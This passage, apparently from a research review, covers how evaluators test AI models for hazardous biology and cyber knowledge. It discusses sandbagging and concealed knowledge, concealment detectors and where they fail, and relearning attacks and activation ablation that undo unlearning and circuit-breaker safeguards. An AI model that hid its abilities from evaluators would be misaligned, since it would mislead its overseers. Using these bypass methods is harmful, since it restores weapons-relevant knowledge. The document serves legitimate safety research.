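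A success rate of 1% may still be dangerous, because an attacker with 300 tries would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A model with a success rate of 0.01% would probably fail every attempt in a 300-attempt test but succeed about a hundred times across a million attempts by users.

Repeated attempts help an attacker more when successes are easy to recognise. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the computer confirms a success at once, so an attacker can let the model keep trying. But someone who receives 300 different protocols for growing a virus, only one of which works, may need years in a laboratory to find it.

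*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines capability by probability of success, and separates the tasks a model solves reliably from those where its chance is effectively zero. In between are tasks it sometimes solves. A safety case may have to count these as things the model can do, even though a business might reasonably say it "can't" do them. No finite number of failures can show that the probability of success is exactly zero.

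Evaluators cannot practically measure the risk of a rare catastrophe by counting failures. Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative limit of one in ten million per year for an event that kills at least a thousand people. Confirming this by observation alone would take about thirty million years of operation without such an event. Goemans and colleagues set no numerical limit because they think nobody can yet evaluate one reliably, which seems the more honest choice for now.

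The 1% figure also depends on the attempts being independent. If the evaluator made ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and the model nearly always gets the same result on the same task, the test provides little more information than 30 attempts would. The upper limit is then closer to 10%. Either limit applies only to tasks like those in the sample, with similar prompts and tools. If users have a search engine and the evaluators didn't, the test is weak evidence of what users can achieve.

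Faults in the test can produce failures too. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns against treating one failed item as evidence of a missing capability, since the cause may be unstable generation, ambiguous wording or a marking program that misread the answer. It recommends looking for patterns across groups of similar items. This removes accidental errors but not systematic ones, such as a marking program misreading every answer in a certain format.

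The calculation also depends on whether the model tried. If only 15 of the 300 failures were real attempts, only those 15 count as evidence, and the model's success rate when it tries could be as high as 18%. If it never tried, the test provides no evidence about its ability, however many times it is repeated.

### Telling concealed knowledge from missing knowledge

To test whether elicitation works, researchers need models with hidden abilities that they already know about. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and to behave like less capable models otherwise. The researchers could then check whether a given elicitation method recovered the full performance without the password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough. This is encouraging, but the researchers had built in the concealment themselves,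 and the models did not act to preserve it. Fine-tuning this way also requires good demonstrations, which may not exist for an ability that no human has.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) used models that already concealed information. Chinese developers train their models to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The Qwen3 models in the study often gave false answers about these subjects but occasionally gave true ones, so they had at least some of the knowledge. The researchers asked the models 90 questions and compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts drawn from an uncensored model.

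Several simple methods produced more truthful answers. Two of them were removing the usual chat format so that the model continued a piece of text, and putting 16 truthful answers to other questions in the prompt. Fine-tuning on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects also helped, even though it taught the model nothing about Tiananmen Square. When asked to judge its own answers, a censored model could identify the false ones nearly as well as an uncensored model could.

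None of these methods eliminated false answers completely. An answer that is still false after elicitation could come from concealed knowledge or from a real gap, so it is hard to prove that a model is ignorant. Casademunt and colleagues had favoured questions that the model sometimes answered correctly, which gave them good reason to think it had relevant knowledge. An evaluator of an unfamiliar hazard would lack that advantage.

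An evaluator may not even know which subject to ask about. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) therefore looked for signs of concealment in a model's writing on other subjects. They made models hide what they knew about a harmless topic, such as athletes or wars, and asked them for short stories. They then tested whether a second, smaller model could identify from the stories which models were hiding something.

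The detector was about 98% accurate when further training had produced the concealment, apparently because this training made the models' writing more repetitive and less fluent. Its accuracy was 63% when the prompt had instructed the model to conceal, compared with 50% for guessing. With models of 70 billion weights or more, it did no better than chance on prompted concealment, even after being trained on stories by the same model. Ten graduate students who tried the task on a smaller model were right 64% of the time when the concealment was prompted, but they often disagreed with one another.

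Ashok and colleagues recommend giving auditors access to the weights, so they can question a model without any hidden prompt. This would defeat the concealment that was hardest for their detector to catch. But if a system hid its knowledge because of its own goals, the cause would be in the weights, and the auditor could not leave it out like a prompt. Neither experiment tested such a model.

### Abilities that a human test would miss

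Even a system that makes a full, honest effort may fail a test that suits it poorly. People usually learn to add before they learn calculus, so a person who cannot add almost certainly cannot do calculus. Language models don't learn subjects in that order. Some earlier models could write working programs but miscounted the letters in a word, partly because they received text as tokens instead of letters.

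Goemans and colleagues suggest that evaluators start with the "easiest" threats, reasoning that a model incapable of these is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. Clymer and colleagues also treat failure on simpler versions of a task as evidence about the full version. Both arguments need a ranking of difficulty, and the available rankings come mostly from human experience. This weakens the margin of safety, because a task that is easy for people may be hard for a model. A model might be unable to open an account on a website because it handles browsers badly, but still be very good at finding flaws in computer code.

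The form of a test can hide an ability too. In 2023, language models did much better on a set of abstract visual puzzles when researchers divided the puzzles into tokens differently. The puzzles and the models' weights had not changed, so the earlier presentation was mainly what had held the models back. Psychologists who compare people with other animals face a similar problem. A dog that ignores a written instruction may still be able to fetch, so a fair test gives each subject the conditions in which it does best.

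Fine-tuning partly solves this problem, because it can adapt a model to the test even if nobody knows what the obstacle was. But the demonstrations still come from people, and Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that a model might fail to learn the demonstrated method even though it could succeed with one the evaluators did not think of. Despite its weaknesses, reinforcement learning helps here because it rewards any method that works, as long as the model sometimes succeeds or at least earns partial credit. Using both demonstrations and reinforcement learning seems better than relying on demonstrations alone.

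Evaluators can also look at scaling trends, which show how performance changes as developers use more data and computing power. A model that scores far below the trend for its family may be sandbagging, or the evaluators may have tested it badly. Goemans and colleagues add that a model would need a sudden jump in ability to evade fine-tuning, and that a smooth trend is some evidence against such a jump. But the trend is based on test scores, so if the test misses an ability that every model in the family has, the trend can still be smooth even though every score is too low.

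A model can influence a test result by withholding effort, but not the evidence from its training data. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model knows how to culture a certain virus, and that a model with this knowledge would fail the test 20% of the time. After a failure, the chance that it has the knowledge falls to about 17%. If the developer had filtered virology out of the pretraining data, and the evaluator had therefore started at 5%, a failure would lower the chance to about 1%. In the worst case, a model with the knowledge would always hide it, so a failure would leave the two starting figures unchanged at 50% and 5%.

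## Experiments that remove knowledge after training

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge of a hazardous subject from a trained model without the expense of training a new one. If it worked fully, the model would be unable to pass a test on that subject, however cleverly it was prompted, but most experiments so far have found a weaker effect.

### The WMDP study

To measure unlearning, researchers need a test of dangerous knowledge that is safe to publish. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark* (short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), released 4,157 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. The questions cover knowledge that precedes, is closely related to or forms part of the knowledge needed to build a weapon, but they do not ask how to build one. The researchers held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive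 to publish. Models scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, which is some evidence that the public questions work as a proxy for more sensitive knowledge.

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on two sets of text. The forget set came from biology papers and computer code related to the questions, and the retain set came from Wikipedia. In the version of the method that most later researchers tested, called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), training minimises

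L = E_forget ‖M(t) − c·u‖² + α × E_retain ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖².

M(t) is the model's activations for token *t* at a chosen layer, and M₀(t) is the original model's activations for the same token at that layer. The vector *u* is a fixed random direction, and *c* sets how far to push activations in that direction. Minimizing the forget term moves every hazardous passage toward the same meaningless activations, while minimizing the retain term keeps activations on other text close to the original model's. α sets the balance between the two terms.

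Another version, called CUT, pushes activations along the difference between two prompts, one telling the model it is a novice at a topic such as bioterrorism and the other telling it it is an expert. CUT lowered the biology score of Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, from 65.5% to 29.3%. It also lowered the model's cybersecurity score from 42.9% to 24.9%, about the 25% expected from guessing. The model's score on MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The larger Yi-34B dropped from 76.3% to 30.9% in biology, but its MMLU score fell further than Zephyr's, from 72.9% to 69.0%.

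Unlearning mostly damaged knowledge closely related to the hazardous material. Scores on MMLU's college biology and computer science questions held up, but scores on its virology and computer security questions fell sharply. These losses barely show in the MMLU average, because a fall of 25 points in one of 57 equally weighted subjects lowers it by only about 0.4 points. Li and colleagues didn't try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the gain in safety would justify the loss of general ability.

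Li and colleagues had some evidence that the knowledge was gone. Simple classifiers trained on the unlearned models' activations could pick out the right answers only slightly more often than chance. An automated search for a prompt that would extract an answer succeeded on the original Yi-34B within 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500. However, the search used only one question from each of the two subjects. Li and colleagues acknowledged that their method does not stop someone who has the weights from teaching the model the subject again.

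Circuit breaking, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, also disturbs a model's activations on harmful text and preserves them on ordinary text. But it turns the harmful activations at right angles to their original direction instead of pushing them towards a random one. This is meant to disrupt a harmful answer that the model has started to write. It can work even if the model still has the knowledge, so circuit breaking is closer to a barrier built into the weights than to erasure.

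### Retraining as a test of erasure

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, fine-tuned the published RMU version of Zephyr-7B on between 5 and 1,000 examples. The examples came from the forget set, from general biology text with the hazardous material left out, or from Wikipedia articles almost unrelated to that material. They then retested the model on the WMDP biology questions.

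The original model scored 64.4% and the unlearned one 29.9%. Fine-tuning the unlearned model on ten examples of general biology raised its score to 61.6%, and a thousand examples brought it back to the original model's score. Fine-tuning on ten examples lowered its MMLU score by less than two points.

This version of the test had 1,273 biology questions, so the rise from 29.9% to 61.6% means about 400 more correct answers. Ten passages of general biology cannot contain the answers to hundreds of questions about dangerous pathogens, so the knowledge must still have been in the model's weights. A model that had never learned the material might get better at the test's format with a little extra training, but it would still have to guess the answers. The unlearning had hidden the knowledge, and almost any further training was enough to uncover it.

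Łucki and colleagues also restored the score to 64.7% without changing any weights, by cancelling a particular direction in the activations at each layer. This is even stronger evidence, because the model had no further training from which it could have learned the answers.

The study compared RMU with ordinary refusal training on the same subject. The model trained to refuse scored 27.9% before fine-tuning and 57.0% after fine-tuning on ten examples of general biology. By this test, the RMU model was slightly easier to restore than the one trained to refuse. A model trained with a third method, negative preference optimisation, recovered less, to 52.7%, but the method had lowered its MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%.

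General biology is arguably still related to dangerous biology. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that avoids this problem by using facts that nobody could work out, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Under their strict definition, if unlearning has erased the fact, the weights should be the same whichever year is right, apart from random variation in training. In symbols, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, Y is the correct answer and I is mutual information, the same quantity that Touchette and Lloyd used for controllers.

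Nobody can compute this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it. They chose facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of different events in the twentieth century, and divided them into five groups of 157. After making Llama 3 8B unlearn all five groups, they retrained it on four and tested it on the fifth. Learning when a treaty was signed doesn't reveal the date of an unrelated earthquake, so if the model gets the earthquake right after this retraining, it must have retained the date through unlearning.

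They tried RMU and two other methods, each at a strength that reduced accuracy on retained subjects by no more than 5%. For knowledge from pretraining, the unlearned models regained at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. This figure slightly overstates the recovery because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 65% after retraining, 88% of that is about 57%, and on four-option questions the unlearned model would still have regained about 80% of the original's advantage over guessing.

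Deeb and Roger also taught models invented birthdays by fine-tuning and then had the models unlearn them. Their results suggest that knowledge from fine-tuning is easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. Researchers who test unlearning on invented facts may therefore overestimate how well it would work on virology.

As with other forms of elicitation, failing to recover the answers is weaker evidence than recovering them. If fine-tuning doesn't bring the answers back, the unlearning may only have slowed the process, and someone who fine-tuned for longer might have succeeded.

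### Why the knowledge stays behind

Unlearning lowers the score on the forget set by whatever change is easiest, which need not involve the weights that hold the knowledge. *Erase or Hide?* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each neuron, a single number within the activations, contributed to the right answer. It multiplied the neuron's value by the effect that a small change in that value would have on the answer's probability. If unlearning erased a fact, the neurons that supported the right answer should have stopped doing so. In most cases, the larger change was that other neurons had begun to lower the answer's probability. Later training only has to weaken their effect for the answer to return.

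Yang and colleagues added a penalty that discourages the opposing neurons, and tested it on models with three billion weights that had to forget facts about celebrities. They then retrained Llama 3.2 on a tenth of the forgotten facts and tested it on the others. A model unlearned with RMU got 52.6% of these right, and theirs got 14.8%. Their method lowered accuracy on facts the model was meant to keep from 89.2% to 84.7%, while RMU lowered it to 77.8%. Their advantage in resisting retraining nearly disappeared when the retraining used ordinary instructions instead of forgotten facts (13.3% against 14.3%). A celebrity's nationality is also much easier to separate from other knowledge than virology is.

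Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, give a more geometric explanation. Activations vary a lot along a few directions, which many different texts share, and only a little along thousands of others. Unlearning mostly changes the shared directions. Retraining on almost any similar text then reverses the change, often by more than 90%. Under simplifying assumptions, they derive that the share reversed after T steps of retraining is roughly

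1 − exp(−*c*σ²T),

where σ² is the variance along a direction and *c* is a constant. Suppose one direction has a hundred times the variance of another. By the time retraining has undone 99% of the change along the high-variance direction, it has undone only about 4.5% along the low-variance one. Their method therefore removes the shared directions from the calculation, so that unlearning has to work through the others.

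They tested this on the biology part of WMDP with Llama 3.1 8B, using Deeb and Roger's retraining test. They got their best results by combining the method with two earlier techniques, MLP Breaking and CIR. MLP Breaking turns activations away from their original direction, much like circuit breaking. CIR, which Filip Sondej and Yushi Yang proposed in 2025, removes the shared directions from each training update.

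| Method | Biology score after unlearning | Biology score after retraining | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% | 45.5% |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% | 58.7% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 64.8% |
| The same, with the method of Xiao and colleagues | 22.8% | 26.4% | 64.5% |

This is a large improvement on the methods of 2024. After retraining, the best model scored close to chance, and it had lost less than one point on MMLU. But most of the gain came from CIR, and the newer method removed only about three more points. The newer method made more difference in cybersecurity, where it reduced the score after retraining from 37.2% to 31.6%, which is still above chance.

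Under the formula, recovery is also slower but still possible. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that even very long retraining would not reliably rebuild the low-variance directions. However, their main experiments used one retraining procedure with a limited set of facts, and they did not test whether unusual prompts could recover the knowledge. They warn against treating unlearning as a guarantee of safety. Their MMLU figure is an average, so it could hide a serious loss in virology alone.

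### Distilling into a fresh model

If old knowledge survives in a model's weights, a developer could train new weights through distillation. In distillation, a "student" model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns to each possible next token. Developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper copies of large models.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used distillation to show that a model's behaviour is a poor guide to what it has lost. They trained a small model (100 million weights) on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a control model on only the English. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the control on both languages until their outputs were almost identical. When they retrained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster than the control. A third model, which started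 from random weights and was trained to imitate the same control, learned Korean about as slowly as the control.

All three models behaved almost identically before the retraining, so testing only their answers would not have told them apart. This weakens an inability argument based on wrong answers.

A developer who wants to remove knowledge from an existing model has no such control to imitate, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model as the teacher. The student learns the abilities that appear in the teacher's outputs, but little of the knowledge that remains in the teacher without appearing there. These students relearned Korean much more slowly than their teachers. Some relearned it almost as slowly as the control, which stands in for a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

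The student also inherits the teacher's faults. In a second experiment, the models had to keep addition and subtraction but forget multiplication and division. After unlearning with RMU, the teacher got only 62% of the addition and subtraction right, compared with 80% for a method that makes the model's answers on forgotten material as uncertain as possible. The RMU teacher's student was also less resistant to relearning.

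Training a student from scratch takes a lot of computing power. To reduce the bill, Lee and colleagues damaged the unlearned model and then repaired it by distillation. They set the student's starting weights to

θ = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN,

where N is random noise and β sets its scale. With α at 0, the student is simply the unlearned model. With α and β both at 1, it starts from nothing. Higher values of α destroy more of the hidden knowledge but make the repair more expensive. At its strongest setting, the method matched the control's resistance to relearning with 60–80% of the computing power needed to retrain from scratch, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

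Sixty percent of the cost of retraining a large model is still a lot of money. But a developer who already planned to distil the model could unlearn the hazardous subject first at little extra cost. Lee and colleagues report that their method also makes unlearning on WMDP more robust, but the close match with a filtered model comes from the small experiments with Korean and arithmetic.

### What erasure would leave unsolved

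Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, share Bostrom and Carlsmith's worry that even if one of these methods erased everything in the forget set, the model could rebuild a dangerous ability from what it kept. For example, a model that has lost one way to synthesise a chemical could find another using its remaining knowledge of chemistry. They support this mainly by argument, without an experiment of their own, but the method does have a real gap, because a forget set lists examples of knowledge, whereas the developer wants to prevent an ability that may draw on several subjects.

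Removing knowledge can also make a model less safe. A coding assistant that no longer understands security flaws may fail to notice them in the code it writes. Damage from repeated removals also adds up. If each removal reduced the model's remaining usefulness by 1%, fifty would reduce it by about 40%. Barez and colleagues think unlearning suits privacy better than safety, because a request to delete someone's personal data at least specifies what to remove.

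### Closed models

Most of the recovery methods described so far need access to the weights. People who use a closed model through a website can only send it text. Li and colleagues designed their method for that situation and say it does not protect open models. The relearning tests alone therefore don't show that unlearning is useless for closed models.

The evidence from prompting is mixed. Doshi and Cooper Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that rephrasing a question, or putting five worked examples before it, could raise accuracy more than tenfold on models unlearned with RMU or an older method. A tenfold rise must start below 10%, which is worse than guessing on a four-option test, so part of it may only mean that the model had begun to give usable answers. Łucki and colleagues describe the amount of knowledge recovered this way as moderate. They recovered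 more by placing specially constructed text before each question, which raised the RMU model's score from 29.9% to 53.9%. But they used the model's weights to find that text, and some of the most effective versions left the model unable to hold a normal conversation, so a user who wanted practical help would have gained less than the score suggests.

Unlearning is easier to undo if the company lets customers fine-tune its model, as some do. Ten harmless examples were enough to undo RMU, and screening customers' training data for hazardous material would not catch them. Li and colleagues propose repeating the unlearning after each customer's fine-tuning, before the model is used again. This could hide the hazardous knowledge again, but the customer's model would lose some ability each time.

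A company that keeps its model closed can also give different users different versions. Li and colleagues suggest giving the public the unlearned version and letting approved virologists and security researchers use the original. Legitimate users would then lose much less, as long as the company can verify who they are. But the company would still have a model with all the dangerous knowledge, and anyone who stole it would not need to undo any unlearning.

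Outsiders cannot run a relearning test on a closed model, and they could learn little from its answers alone, as Lee and colleagues' experiment shows. To find out whether the model has lost its knowledge of a subject or merely stopped showing it, they need the developer to retrain a copy and publish the result, or to let an independent auditor do so.

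## Experiments that withhold knowledge during training

Pretraining filtering avoids the main weakness of unlearning, which is that further training can recover the suppressed knowledge. A model that was never trained on a hazardous text has no suppressed knowledge of it to recover. However, the developer has to decide what to leave out before training begins, and correcting a mistake may mean training the model again.

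### Filtering by document

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some with text about dangerous biology and some without. Most of the researchers worked at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, or the UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute. Other openly documented studies of the time used models with fewer than two billion weights.

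Each model read 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion from a mixture richer in scientific papers and worked questions. The filter used a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had picked out from about 15,000 papers in WMDP's biology forget set. It flagged any document containing at least two of these terms, which came to 8.42% of the web documents (about 35 million of 410 million) and 9.36% of the documents in the final mixture.

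The "strong" filter removed everything it flagged. The "weak" filter did the same for the web pages, but in the final mixture it removed a flagged document only if a second model also classified it as hazardous. This second model was a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. The weak filter removed 4.96% of the final mixture.

In a labelled test set, the keyword list caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Its terms included "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly", a birth defect, so it would have removed a harmless page that mentioned both. O'Brien and colleagues chose to accept these false positives so that the list would miss fewer hazardous documents.

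Searching for keywords takes very little compute. Even with the classifier checking flagged documents in both stages, building and running the filter took 2.6 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.83% of the 3.14 × 10²² needed to train one model. Distillation after unlearning takes far more compute, but filtering adds this little only for a developer who was going to train a new model anyway.

| Model | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
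|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

When the options were hidden, the prompt contained only the question, and the researchers checked which of the four answers the model gave the highest probability. Guessing would score 25% in either format. The strong filter removed all measurable knowledge according to the hidden-options test. When the options were shown, the filtered models kept at least half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing.

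### What a multiple-choice score measures

Some of that remaining advantage may come from skill at taking tests. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the full set of 1,273 WMDP biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues gave three other language models the options without the questions, and each scored above 50%. There were 405 questions that all three got right, so the researchers excluded those from the options-shown scores in the table.

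The strongly filtered model scored 49% on the 405 questions and 40% on the full set, although it had been trained on little of the material. RMU brought another model down to 29.9% on the full set. The comparison is loose because the two models differ in other ways, but a score near 25%, which researchers tend to treat as a sign that the knowledge has gone, may mean that unlearning has disrupted even the model's ability to make a sensible guess.

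Filtering might also have lowered scores by removing examples of multiple-choice biology questions, leaving the model unfamiliar with the format. To check, the researchers fine-tuned the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, excluding hazardous ones. Both models' scores on hazardous biology rose by about two points, so unfamiliarity with the format explains little of the gap.

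WMDP also leaves out practical laboratory advice, which might depend on different text from the papers that supplied the keywords.

### Why filtering outlasts unlearning

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by fine-tuning them on the hazardous papers for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, or two passes through the papers. The longest attack in ten earlier studies they compared ran for 3,000 steps. The filtered models resisted better than models protected by circuit breaking in every tampering test but one. The researchers reported a more than tenfold improvement over earlier safeguards.

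A milder test gives better evidence of what was in the weights. Fine-tuning the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly made circuit breaking ineffective, but it did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. As in the relearning tests on unlearned models, unrelated text can only uncover knowledge the model already has, so the filtered models apparently had little of it.

This is the main reason filtering lasts longer. Someone attacking a filtered model has to supply the missing knowledge.

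The attack needs little computing power. Its 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, or 34 processor-hours, compared with about 15,600 to train the model. O'Brien and colleagues think the data would be harder to get. The WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and collecting truly dangerous papers would take more expertise. But they note that nobody knows how the effort of assembling such a collection relates to how well a model learns from it.

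Another attack, which altered the models' activations directly, worked surprisingly well when the answer options were shown but failed when they were hidden. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it taught the models general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

### Filtering by token

Hazardous and harmless text often appear in the same document, so removing whole documents also discards harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, too few to show dangerous abilities, so the researchers used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They tried to make the models bad at medicine but keep them good at biology.

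The training data came from educational web pages, and only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens. A document classifier flagged 18% of them as medical, but about half of the tokens in those documents were not medical. Filtering by document therefore discarded a lot of useful text and still left medical phrases scattered through the rest. A model can learn from scattered phrases like these. Rathi and Radford point out that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from occasional French phrases in English documents.

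A small classifier, trained on labels derived from another model's internal features, labeled every token. In one version, loss masking, the new model could read medical tokens as context, but training never adjusted its weights to predict them. The other version, removal, also replaced each medical token with a placeholder.

Rathi and Radford compared filtering by token with filtering by document on models with 521 million weights, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering by token reduced the models' ability in biology less than filtering by document did.

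They measured the effect on medicine as a compute slowdown, meaning how much more computing power a filtered model needs to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one. For the largest models, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. At 7,000-fold, a filtered model trained with 7 × 10²⁰ operations predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 10¹⁷. With document filtering, it would match an unfiltered model trained with about 2.3 × 10¹⁹.

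The 7,000-fold figure is probably rough, because it seems to depend on extending the trend below the smallest model that Rathi and Radford trained. The largest model took about 4 × 10²⁰ operations to train and the smallest about 4 × 10¹⁷, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, with 20 tokens of training data per weight. Dividing the largest model's total by 7,000 gives about 6 × 10¹⁶ operations, which is less than the smallest model took.

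The effect was also large in other tests. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When Rathi and Radford asked the largest models common health questions, those trained with token filtering answered correctly at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. Asked how adults usually get botulism, a kind of food poisoning, one token-filtered model listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

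### Why the effect grew with scale

The slowdown was larger for larger models, which is encouraging for developers whose models are bigger still. A simple calculation shows where the growth comes from. Suppose the error in predicting medical text falls with training compute C as C⁻ᵃ for unfiltered models and more slowly, as C⁻ᵇ, for filtered ones. An unfiltered model then needs compute of only C^(b/a) to match a filtered model trained with C, and the slowdown is

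C ÷ C^(b/a) = C^(1 − b/a).

The slowdown grows with C whenever *b* is smaller than *a*, as it was in the experiments. If *b*/*a* were 0.8, for example, a hundred times more compute would make the slowdown about 2.5 times larger.

The filtered models still got better at predicting medical text as they grew, though they fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size. This widening gap is not enough for an inability argument, because a model is dangerous if it knows enough to help with an attack, no matter how much more an unfiltered model would know.

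Resistance to fine-tuning is also less reassuring at scale. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on medical papers until each did as well on such papers as the unfiltered model. Larger models needed an amount of fine-tuning that was a smaller share of the computing power used for pretraining. That share fell fastest for unlearning with RMU, so filtering's advantage over unlearning grew with scale, even though both became relatively easier to undo. At 1.8 billion weights, token removal took 13 times as much fine-tuning to reverse as RMU, while document filtering took only 1.5 times as much.

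Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend could reverse. A much larger model might learn a dangerous ability from the few passages that a filter missed.

### Refusing to discuss a subject the model does not know

A developer may want a filtered model to decline questions about the missing subject, because a confident wrong answer about botulism can be harmful too. Some researchers have doubted that a filtered model can do this, because they think a model has to understand a hazard to recognise it.

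Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the ordinary ones. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

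The proposed explanation is that a model can separate words it has seen in training from words it has not, which is enough for a blanket refusal. This ability is less useful for finer distinctions. Models trained with token filtering were much worse than unfiltered ones at telling text about neurology from text about infectious disease. A developer who filtered out both topics would have trouble teaching the model to discuss one but not the other.

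Filtering seems much less effective against bad behaviour that requires no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested two models with 1.7 billion weights, one of which another group had trained without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and examples in the prompt could more easily make it misbehave. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents. An insult needs no rare facts, so a model can learn to write one from ordinary text. If they are right, developers can use filtering to limit a model's knowledge but not to give it good motives.

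### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Filtering does not control how a model behaves on the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching their filtered models falsehoods. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with wrong names, numbers and mechanisms, then mixed the rewritten papers into the data for the last stage of training. This added no clear protection and often raised the models' scores on hazardous biology. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit shortcuts in the test.

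In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) had more success with a simpler method. They removed the most strongly medical documents, up to 20% of all tokens, and trained models on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents, adjusting the weights to make medical text less probable. This increases the computing power needed for pretraining by about 2% and the memory by between a third and a half.

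They measured each model's resistance by how many tokens of medical papers it had to be trained on to match an unfiltered model's performance on such papers. In this test, they applied RMU to a model whose training data they had already filtered by document.

| Weights | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
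| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

At the largest model size, undoing DETER took 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning, about 20 times as much as undoing document filtering alone. But that is only about the length of twenty novels, or 0.01% of the model's pretraining data.

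The difference between this result and the 305 million tokens in the *Deep Ignorance* attack probably comes from what each study measured. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether much larger models could answer questions about particular facts, while Glarou and Jaggi tested how well small models predicted the text of medical papers. A model can probably improve at predicting this text quickly by picking up the papers' vocabulary and style, before it has learned much medicine. The comparison between methods within each study is more informative than the number of tokens in either.

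DETER also makes it less clear what a filtered model lacks. Gradient ascent adjusts the weights using medical documents, so the subject has still influenced the finished model. Part of the model's resistance could come from an obstacle to learning rather than ignorance. Glarou and Jaggi leave open whether the method works by removing leftover medical knowledge or by changing how the model organises what it knows.

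The experiments also show that poor performance before an attack is a weak predictor of how long the protection will last. At the largest size, the RMU model began with a slightly larger deficit on medical questions than the DETER model, but recovered with about a fourteenth as much fine-tuning. In another test, Glarou and Jaggi let ordinary training and suppression share the running averages that the training procedure keeps of its past adjustments. This made suppression look far stronger at the end of pretraining, but nearly all of the extra effect vanished within the first few steps of fine-tuning.

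### Costs to other abilities

Filtering does little measured harm to general ability. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, the strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points and the weak filter by 0.1. The average of the four general tests was higher with the weak filter, but this improvement may be mostly noise. Most of it came from one test, predicting the last word of a passage, on which the unfiltered model scored 47% in one set of results and 52% in another.

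Neighbouring subjects lose more. Rathi and Radford found that token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but not in other sciences or the humanities. Glarou and Jaggi measured how much the models' error on exam questions rose compared with an unfiltered model. These are their results at 1.03 billion weights, using the same logarithmic penalty as in pretraining:

| Method | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects |
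|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 |
| Filtering, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 |
| DETER | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 |

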